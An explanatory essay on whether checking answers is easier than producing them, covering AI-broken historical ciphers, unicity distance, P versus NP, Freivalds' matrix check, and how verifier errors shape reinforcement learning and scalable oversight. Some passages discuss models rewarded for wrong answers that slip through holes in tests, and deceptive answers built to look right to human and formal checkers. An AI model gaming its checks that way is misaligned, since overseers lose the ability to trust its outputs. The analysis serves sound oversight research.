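# Checking answers that people could not produce, and whether it lets AI be trained beyond human ability

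## What is the gap between producing an answer and checking it?

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking that every row, column and box holds each digit once takes only a minute. The generation-verification gap is how much easier, or more reliable, it is to check an answer than to produce one. The gap can also be zero or negative, because some claims are quick to make but take years to test.

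The gap matters for AI because of how developers now train models. A model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer. So if people can check answers they could not have found themselves, developers may be able to train AI well past human ability using only the judgement people already have.

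### Ciphers: hard to break, easy to read

People using general-purpose AI models broke dozens of historical ciphers in 2026, most of them in the autumn. One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, giving the positions of French and allied troops. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the cipher in six hours, and that Carter Church, the engineer who used it, needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking. Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. The letter had lain ignored in an archive, so the fact that it went unsolved is weak evidence that it was hard to solve. Tomokiyo's list provides better evidence of hard problems, and AI users had cracked most of it since mid-September.

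A cipher by the seventeenth-century Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart consists of two lines of 32 numbers each. A journal posed it as an open problem in 1899, and solvers tried letter frequencies and substitution tables without success. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes asking Anthropic's model to solve an unsolved cipher of its choice. The model picked this one and solved it in 44 minutes. The key was the book in which the cipher appears, which contains 32 petitions. The first number in each line gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number gives the position of a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of these words spell out a rhymed couplet praying for Charles II. Anyone with the edition the model used can check the solution in an afternoon by repeating the count. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude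 Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, thought the result typical of what AI does well, which is work with "lots of searching and testing".

A decoded text can make sense and still be wrong. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church called the solution "mechanically testable" and put the chance that a wrong key would give coherent, historically consistent output at essentially zero. A solver can work out when such a claim is justified by using the unicity distance, which is the amount of coded text needed before only one key is likely to give a sensible reading. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, calculated it in 1949.

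Take a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another according to a fixed table. There are 26! possible tables, about 4 × 10^26, and log2(26!) is about 88.4, so the key amounts to 88.4 bits. A letter picked at random carries log2(26), or 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries only about 1.5, because its neighbours make it partly predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English, and it means that a random string of n letters has roughly a 2^(−3.2n) chance of reading as English. Multiply by the number of keys, and the expected number of wrong keys that still give readable English is about

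2^(88.4 − 3.2n).

For a text of 20 letters, the expected number of wrong readings is about 22 million. It falls to one at about 28 letters (88.4/3.2), and to around one in 800 billion at 40. In *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, Shapiro assumes slightly more redundancy and gets 25 letters, or 31 for 99.8% confidence that no false solution exists, and wonders whether even that is strict enough. Bigger keys need longer texts. For a cipher that spreads 26 letters over 63 symbols, Shapiro's formula gives a key of about 262 bits, which Shapiro notes is an overestimate, and the text would need roughly 80 letters. A reading can also be checked against known history, as Church mentioned, but this arithmetic doesn't include that check.

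A fluent reading proves very little if the coded text is shorter than the unicity distance, the length at which only one key is likely to produce a sensible message. Under a cipher with a five-letter key, the letters WNAIW decode to RIVER with one key and to WATER with another. In *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), Tomokiyo wrote that a coded passage in a 1574 letter from the French ambassador to Denmark may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov avoided this problem by finding a 1578 letter with the decipherment written in its margin.

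A long text doesn't help if the solver has too many choices, because each free choice effectively lengthens the key. Shapiro's example is R. H. Winnick's claim that Shakespeare hid the name WRIOTHESLEY in the *Sonnets*. Winnick based it on three lines, out of more than 2,100, that contain all the letters needed to spell the name twice. He counted such lines in sonnets by other poets and found about the same rate, but kept the claim.

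The same arithmetic can be used to check an imperfect solution. The model also solved a longer cryptogram by Urquhart, though nine letters make no sense and 44 of the 275 readable positions fit only after moving the count by one to three words. A solver free to move every count by up to three words either way could choose from seven letters at each position. That freedom amounts to 2.8 bits per letter, most of the 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the solver could produce almost any text. With moves at only 44 positions, this freedom totals under 300 bits against about 880 bits of redundancy, so the reading seems reliable. The calculation doesn't show who wrote the numbers. Readers commenting under Schneier's post questioned whether the shorter cipher appears in the original 1653 printing, since the model had worked from an 1834 edition.

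### Generators, verifiers and training

A generator produces a candidate answer, and a verifier checks it. The generator can be a person or an AI model, and the verifier can be a person, a program, an experiment or another model. For Napoleon's letter, GPT-6 Astra was the generator, and Church and Tomokiyo were verifiers. Verifiers make mistakes, and the most important one here is accepting a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate. Shannon's calculation is about this rate. With 2^88 possible keys, nearly all of them wrong, a check has to reject all but a tiny fraction of the wrong keys before passing it is good evidence that a key is right.

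In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores each one, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Imitation, the older method, needs examples of good answers, usually from people, so a model trained this way has trouble surpassing the people who wrote them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verifier is automatic, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described this method as the major new stage that developers added to language model training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

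A lot of work can't be checked automatically, so people have to judge it, and some of it is too long or too technical for them to judge well. Scalable oversight is research into supervising AI systems on such work, often by giving the human judge help from other AI systems.

### Which tasks have a gap

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Wei says the same of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can't see whether it leaks passwords, however. Other tasks take about the same effort either way. For example, the obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Some answers are harder to check than to produce.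 Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

Preparation can widen the gap by making answers easier to check. Checking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of test cases can show whether a program works without anyone reading it line by line. Tests are more useful for going beyond human ability, because an answer key exists only if somebody already knows the answer, while a programmer can often write tests for a program they would not know how to write.

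Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve everything that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei breaks checkability into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
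4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from better to worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

A long substitution cipher has all five properties. A program can score thousands of trial decryptions for their likeness to English, and a half-right key gives half-readable text, so the scores can guide the search toward the right key. The bison diet has the first property at best. As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This is limited support because, as Wei also notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could have failed.

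In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. He expects fast progress on such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts. For other tasks, developers have to hope that skills carry over, or use weaker methods such as imitation.

### The argument, step by step

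Put together, these ideas suggest an argument that would make supervising very capable AI much less of a problem than many researchers expect:

1. To train a model by reinforcement learning, developers need a check on its answers. They do not need a correct answer to show it.
2. People can check answers better than they can produce them.
3. So developers can train models to give answers that no person could have produced.
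4. So they need no new research into overseeing AI systems that are more capable than people.

The first step describes how reinforcement learning works, and few people would dispute it. The second step is less clear, because people use it to mean at least three things.

The claim that checking is *easier than producing* compares the two, and both can be hard. Judging whether the data from a particle collider support a discovery is easier than building the collider, but it still takes specialists. The claim that checking is *easy* is about effort. If someone says a coded message reads WATER, reading that word takes almost no effort, but it is no evidence that the message wasn't RIVER. The claim that checking is *reliable enough to train on* is about errors. Adding two 900-digit numbers a second time is a reliable check even though it saves no work.

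Step 3 depends on the claim about reliability, which must hold for answers the checker could not have produced. Suppose a model finds a right answer once in a thousand attempts, and the checker passes every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, one right answer and about ten wrong ones earn the reward. Most of the training signal then pushes the model towards wrong answers, even if checking took little effort and solving the problem would have taken far more.

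### Who holds which part

Wei and Karpathy think that for many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Neither thinks this is true of every task. Wei lists some where checking is harder than producing, and Karpathy expects AI to improve more slowly at creative and strategic work. In these essays they discuss where AI will improve fastest, and they don't argue that oversight research is unnecessary.

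The best-known defence of the second step is Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while Leike led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike called it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. The examples include formal problems, where most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, as well as spectator sports, smartphones, employees' performance and the peer review of research papers. Leike also gave exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Leike warned that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones, and that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

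Leike did not go on to the fourth step. His plan relied on recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. He hoped that a person with such help would keep an advantage over a generator about as capable as the assistants. He expected this to stop working eventually, but wanted it to last long enough for people to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. That plan is itself scalable oversight, so the principle served as a reason to think the research could succeed rather than a reason to skip it.

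John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that checking is easy. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) explains where Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who thinks that people can delegate much of the alignment work to AI. Wentworth's evidence comes from household goods. Someone who closely researches a randomly chosen chair, keyboard or refrigerator will usually find faults that make life worse and that were worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, Wentworth gives the example of a badly placed chair and screen. The sitter's neck adjusts without the sitter noticing and starts to hurt hours later, and even then the cause is not obvious.

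A commenter closer to Christiano's view objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. Hidden faults in a refrigerator show that checking is imperfect, but they would count against "checking is easier than producing" only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. For most buyers it plainly isn't. This seems right as a defence of the comparison, but it does less to support the argument about training, because a model can go on being rewarded for faults that a check misses. Wentworth replied to a similar complaint that his claim needn't hold for most properties, or even many. If an AI system must have some property for people to survive it, and they can't check for that property, then they can't safely leave the work to AI.

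## Does computer science show that checking is easier than finding?

One of Leike's examples for the principle that evaluation is easier than generation was the belief in computer science that P differs from NP. Roughly, this means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The belief supports the principle less than it seems to, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

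### P, NP and certificates

Suppose a manager at Meta asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that computer scientists call a clique. The example comes from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and three billion users form more than 10^2,200 such groups. But checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up whether each of 44,850 pairs are friends, which takes a computer a moment.

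The list of names is a certificate, meaning extra material that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check. "Quick" here means polynomial time, where the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

- P is the class of yes/no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A "no" doesn't need one.

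Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and answer the question itself. The P versus NP question is whether everything in NP is also in P. Although the definitions are about yes/no questions, a fast way to tell whether a clique of 300 exists could also be used to find one. You would remove users one at a time, repeat the test after each removal, and put back any user whose removal changes the answer to "no". The 300 users left at the end are the clique.

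Anyone with a checker can also generate answers, though usually very slowly, by trying every possible certificate until one passes. If certificates are m bits long, this takes at most 2^m checks. So for a problem in NP, the generation-verification gap is the time spent searching, and its size depends on how much faster a search can be than trying everything.

A huge number of candidates doesn't prove that the gap between checking and finding is large. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need 13 billion years to try every key for a simple substitution cipher, yet people solve long messages by hand in an evening, using partly right keys as a guide. The slow generator also has a weakness that matters for training, because it stops at the first candidate the checker accepts. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the search may well end on one.

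### The question is still open

AI systems settled several famous problems in this field in the autumn of 2026, but they had not settled P versus NP by December 3, when Fortnow's post appeared. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, now expects one before long. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he was reacting to a week of new results, including proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP differs from VNP. VP versus VNP is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, about computations that use only additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result doesn't settle P versus NP because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than such computations, and the proof offers no technique for dealing with them.

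Another of these results reduced the number of steps that search needs in theory. In the problem 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and has to choose which statements are true and which are false so that every condition is met. With n statements there are 2^n combinations to try. The exponential time hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, and researchers had used it since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. In October OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

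In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The theorem overturned a standard assumption about how long search takes without making any actual 3-SAT problem faster to solve.

### A matrix product: checking without redoing the work

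Matrix multiplication is a clear example of the gap between finding an answer and checking it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n by n matrices, A and B, uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or n³ in all. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that is a billion multiplications.

Now suppose someone claims that a matrix C is the product. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without multiplying A by B:

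1. Pick a column r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the columns from steps 2 and 3 differ.

If C is right, the two columns always agree. As an example of a wrong C, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the check catches the error. Using r = (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

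A wrong C of any size fails the check at least half the time. If the entry in row i and column j is wrong, switching the jth number in r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two columns in row i, so at most one of the two values can make that difference zero, whatever the other numbers in r are. The probability that twenty independent checks all miss an error is therefore at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million. Each check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each of these products takes a million multiplications. Twenty checks therefore take about 60 million multiplications, a seventeenth of the number the schoolbook method needs.

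Some methods are faster than the schoolbook one, but Aaronson's post also reports OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that no method can do much better than n^2.25 arithmetic operations on large matrices. Freivalds' check needs only a fixed multiple of n², so on large matrices it is faster than any method of multiplying them. Unlike the gap for cliques, which is still a conjecture, this gap has been proved, but it is modest. Leaving aside constant factors, n^2.25 is only about 32 times n² when n is a million.

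### Problems that are easier to produce than to check

John Wentworth objects to any use of P versus NP as evidence on this question. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P differs from NP, then some of those problems are harder to solve than to check, but this would not show how many problems are easy to check in the first place.

Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" and ends is one example. But no general method can decide whether every program halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D halts, and stops if H predicts that D runs forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

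People who replied to Wentworth suggested examples that don't depend on impossibility. One is the semiprime, the product of two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying, say, 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but someone given only 8,633 has to search for its factors. When the example was proposed, no published method let ordinary computers factor numbers hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time. Another example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input into a scrambled string and is meant to be infeasible to reverse. Hashing a large prime is easy, but telling whether a given string is the hash of a prime is very hard.

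Both examples rest on unproven assumptions, which look less safe than they did. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of unreleased results. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back at least one major result about breaking codes, but is much less sure what it is. A fast way to factor numbers would invalidate the semiprime example but wouldn't affect the halting problem.

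A commenter objected that "generate" means different things in these examples. In the clique problem, the generator has to find a solution in a particular network. In the halting and semiprime examples, the generator can produce any program or number, and the checker has to judge the result. The objection is fair as a point about P versus NP, but the second situation is common in AI. A developer who asks a model for a secure program lets it choose among countless programs, and then has to judge the one it chose.

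### Sending unclear answers back

Paul Christiano replied that somebody who delegates work doesn't need to judge every possible answer. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the person who asked for it can say "make it taller". Similarly, a programmer who asks for a program that halts might get one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The programmer can reject it without working out whether it halts, since plenty of other programs obviously do.

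Christiano also thought that most people's confidence in checking comes from ordinary experience rather than from P versus NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit it.

Sending answers back works well in reinforcement learning, because rejecting a good answer does little harm when the model can try again. The model described earlier is right once in a thousand attempts, and its checker rewards about ten wrong answers for every right one. If a much stricter checker sent back half the right answers and all but one in 100,000 of the wrong ones, a million attempts would earn rewards for about 500 right answers and ten wrong ones. About 98% of the rewarded answers would then be right, compared with about 9% before.

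This assumes that a checker can recognize enough of the right answers as clearly right. Programs that clearly halt are easy to write. But there may be no drug that a checker could clearly approve today as safe over twenty years, and if the checker rejects every candidate, there is nothing to train on.

### Asking for a certificate

Another commenter argued that the halting example is unfair because the checker gets only the program. The commenter said that checking is never harder than generating if the checker can require any valid kind of certificate. If a generator can, for every case of some yes/no question, either find a proof of "yes" or correctly report that there is none, then a checker can accept an empty certificate and run the generator itself. Checking therefore takes no more computation than generating.

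This generalizes the fact that everything in P is also in NP. It is correct, but it relies on a generator that is always right. Running an AI model a second time would be a poor check because the model could repeat its mistake.

The practical version of the argument is more useful. Someone who multiplied 89 by 97 can supply both factors, and the checker then only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. Someone who hashed a prime can reveal the prime. A programmer who knows that a program halts must have some reason for thinking so, and can write it down. Asking for this information turns a hard check into an easy one, with little extra work for the generator.

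Checking an answer by its certificate, meaning information that lets a checker confirm the answer, works only if a short certificate exists and the generator has it. Every program that halts has a certificate, the number of steps it takes, but some short programs run for so long that nobody could ever count the steps. A strong chess player can often pick the best move without being able to prove that it is best, since the proof would have to cover every reply the opponent could make. A checker who insists on certificates would have to reject that player's judgement even when it is right.

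### Answers made to look right

Wentworth replied to Christiano that the halting example is about more than borderline cases. Checking gets hard when it has to work for any input, especially when an adversary chooses the input. Sending back unclear answers then doesn't help much, because the adversary looks for wrong answers that seem clearly right to both the person and the formal check.

The strict checker above let through only ten wrong answers in a million attempts because nearly all the wrong answers looked doubtful. If one attempt in a thousand were a wrong answer that looked clearly right, the checker would reward about 1,000 of those and only 500 right ones. Being stricter about doubtful answers would not screen out the wrong answers that look right. Unlike human judgement, Freivalds' check has a guarantee that covers every wrong matrix, including one built to deceive, provided that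 its builder couldn't see the random numbers in advance.

Wentworth applied the point to Christiano's everyday examples. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either under the same penalty for errors, and that a decent chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work. He granted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to guard everything, but said that confirming a flaw is usually easy once somebody claims to have found it, so AI systems could do the finding. Debate and related methods, in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, are based on the same idea.

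Christiano asked for an example of software with a security hole that is hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Wentworth replied that people wouldn't expect to notice the examples that would prove Christiano wrong, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. He pointed to juries, which can be unreliable even when a lawyer points out the other side's errors. Another commenter noted that juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

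Christiano seems right about security holes, because whoever claims that a hole exists can show it by breaking in, even if nobody else can follow the reasoning. Researchers can also check how common it is for a flaw to take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. Wentworth's argument is stronger where no test like a break-in exists. For example, if the claimed flaw is that a policy will do harm in thirty years, the judge can only weigh the arguments.

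### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time doesn't show that none are left, as a different commenter pointed out to Christiano. A program's user wants to know that it does what it should, and a list of fixed bugs is only indirect evidence of that.

In complexity theory, the class co-NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "no" has a proof that is quick to check. "Does this program give the right output for every input of up to 64 bits?" is in co-NP if the program is fast and right outputs are easy to recognise. A single input that gives a wrong output proves that the answer is "no". The obvious way to prove a "yes" is to test every input, and there are about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs of exactly 64 bits. Testing them at a billion a second would take 585 years. If only one of them gives a wrong output, a million random tests have about one chance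 in 18 trillion of finding it.

Random tests work far better on matrices than on programs because a single wrong entry in C affects the result for at least half of all possible columns r, while a program can work on every input but one, particularly if someone designed it that way. Similarly, decoding a hidden message in a plan proves that the plan contains one, but failing to decode one, however many times, doesn't prove that it contains none.

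Researchers also don't know whether NP and co-NP are the same class. Most think they differ, which would mean some claims of the form "there is no flaw" have no short certificate. A proof that they differ would also prove that P differs from NP, because a program that solves a problem in P can answer "no" as quickly as "yes".

Some such claims do have short certificates. A number is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it. Vaughan Pratt, an American computer scientist, showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, so a checker doesn't have to try every smaller number. A programmer can sometimes do the same for software by writing a proof that the program works correctly on every input. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can then check each step. The proof may be much harder to write than the program. Somebody also has to state exactly what the program should do,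 and nobody has done that for most of what people want from a product.

### What the theorems say about people

P versus NP is about worst cases and how running time grows as problems get larger. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P could also differ from NP while existing software solves the problems that people care about well enough. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says that, apart from breaking codes, it is getting harder to find examples of things a practical proof that P equals NP would let people do that they can't do already. A proof either way would therefore reveal little about how much easier checking is than finding in engineering or medicine.

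The theory does support one part of the case for training AI beyond human ability. When a task has an exact specification and a correct answer comes with a short certificate, the work of checking doesn't depend on how capable the generator is. Confirming a clique of 300 takes 44,850 lookups whether a student or a superhuman AI found it, and a wrong list fails the check no matter how cleverly it was composed.

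The verifier in the definition of NP is a program that follows its rules without error. A person reading a long proof can get tired, trust a confident tone or skip a step that looks routine. No theorem about P and NP establishes how often people accept wrong answers, so researchers have to measure this by giving people right and wrong answers to judge.

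## How can a check train a system to do better than its checker?

In reinforcement learning, the verifier scores the model's attempts and doesn't have to demonstrate the task. A model can therefore learn to do things that the people who built the verifier can't. For this to work, the verifier must reject nearly all wrong answers, and the model must sometimes produce a right one.

### The training loop

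Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual loop for language models:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that the attempts with good scores become more probable and the others less so.
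4. The adjusted model makes new attempts, at this problem or others, and the loop repeats.

"Good" here means better than the model's other attempts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the arithmetic for GRPO, a widely used version of the loop. Each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

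Suppose one attempt in eight is right. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If six of the eight are right, each right attempt has an advantage of only +0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful because the model most needs to learn from them. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, so one lucky attempt can't have too much influence.

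This calculation does not use a solution that somebody else wrote, whereas imitation trains the model to predict each word of such a solution. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that human ability therefore limits what a model can learn by imitation, although a good imitator might still beat any one of its teachers by combining what they know.

An advantage of imitation is that the model learns something from every word, while in the loop above it gets one number for an attempt that may run to thousands of words. Developers usually combine the two. They first train a model on a huge amount of mostly human text, which produces what researchers call the base model, and then apply reinforcement learning to it.

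### Where the check comes from

| Source of the check | Example | Can it score answers to unsolved problems? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | The key to a mathematics competition | No | Somebody must already have the answer |
| Rule, test run or proof checker | Running a program on test inputs | Yes | It checks only what somebody wrote into it |
| Human judgement | An engineer reviewing a design | Yes, if people can judge the answer | Slow, and people make mistakes |
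| Real-world outcome | Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true | Yes | Often slow, costly or affected by luck |

A stored answer usually comes from somebody who solved the problem, but a person can also start with the answer and construct the problem from it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and ask a model for the factors, or encrypt a message and ask for the text. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, built a training set this way. They gave a model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. A program can check a proposed input just by running the function. This method only works for problems that are easy to construct from their answers, which excludes most open questions in science.

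The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of score that a computer can produce by itself, including the share of tests passed, whether a plan meets its constraints, whether a proof is valid and how well a design performs in a simulator.

People are too slow to score millions of attempts, so developers can collect a smaller number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would have judged an attempt. Sun and colleagues tested whether such a model still works on problems harder than the ones people had graded. They trained it on the three easiest of five levels of competition problems, then used it to score attempts at all five. A small model trained against those scores got 34.0% on the test, better than similar models that had learned from solutions or answer keys at every level. This result is encouraging, but the researchers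 could measure it only because people had already solved the hard problems.

Real-world outcomes are hard to dispute but arrive late. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proposes training a model to predict outcomes, using its predictions to reward the generator immediately, and correcting the predictor as the real results come in. The paper's experiments used the results of running programs in place of real-world outcomes. Those results arrive in seconds, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the method would work for drugs or policies whose effects take years to establish.

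### Work done in advance

Wei's point about preparation matters most because training needs so many checks. Suppose a programmer can either judge each candidate program by reading it for half an hour or spend 40 hours writing tests that check a program in one second. Reading is faster for a single program, but for 100,000 attempts it would take 50,000 hours, while the tests would take 40 hours to write and 28 hours of computer time to run.

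Preparation doesn't always go this far. Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch soccer player. With a list of famous ones, a checker can confirm most answers immediately, but somebody still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

The tests also have to catch wrong programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the standard tests for two sets of coding problems and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Some failed, and those written by weaker models failed more often. Even with unlimited attempts filtered through the standard tests, some of the weaker models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o, then a leading model, was with a single attempt.

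### What a verifier's mistakes do

When few of a model's attempts are right, the share of accepted answers that are right depends heavily on how often the verifier accepts wrong ones. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 90 of those pass. Of the 9,900 wrong ones, 495 pass, so only about 15% of the 585 accepted answers are right. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, about ten would pass, and about 90% of the accepted answers would be right.

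In general, if a share p of attempts is right and the verifier accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

A verifier gets worse as tasks get harder, even if nothing about it changes. This table keeps s at 90%:

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if f is 5% | If f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
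| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |

For most accepted answers to be right, the verifier's false acceptance rate has to be lower than roughly the model's own success rate. A verifier that looks excellent on problems the model solves half the time can therefore be nearly useless on problems the model solves once in a thousand attempts, and those harder problems are the ones that matter for getting past human ability. False acceptances also limit how many attempts are worth making, because a problem that takes many attempts is usually hard. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing.

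How much this harms training depends on whether the mistakes repeat. In a simple form of training, the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. With the 5% verifier, one round raises the share of right answers from 1% to 15%. If the verifier's mistakes are random, in the next round it rejects most of the wrong answers it accepted before. The share rises to 77%, and then to 98% a round later, because each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 18 (90% divided by 5%).

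A set of tests, though, gives the same program the same result every time. A wrong program that gets through a hole in the tests will get through in every round, and the share of right answers stays at 15%. A grader who makes many random mistakes may therefore be safer to train against than a set of tests with one small hole. Training can also make the problem worse by leading the model to produce more of the wrong answers that pass.

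### When no attempt succeeds

A perfect verifier is no help if it has nothing to accept. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,

or about 1%. It takes about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance. In the other 99% of cases every attempt scores 0, so the average is also 0 and so is every advantage. As Cai and colleagues point out, the problem then contributes nothing to the update. The problems at the edge of what a model can do are the ones most likely to go to waste.

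Partial credit can make a correct answer much easier to find. Suppose a task has six choices with ten options each, only one of them right. Guessing all six together succeeds once in a million attempts. If the verifier marks each choice right or wrong as it is made, the model needs about ten guesses per choice, or 60 altogether. This is why the key to a long substitution cipher is easy to find despite the vast number of possible keys. Some tasks don't divide up this way. A proof that is missing one idea may get no credit from a proof checker, and it may be no closer to working than a much worse attempt.

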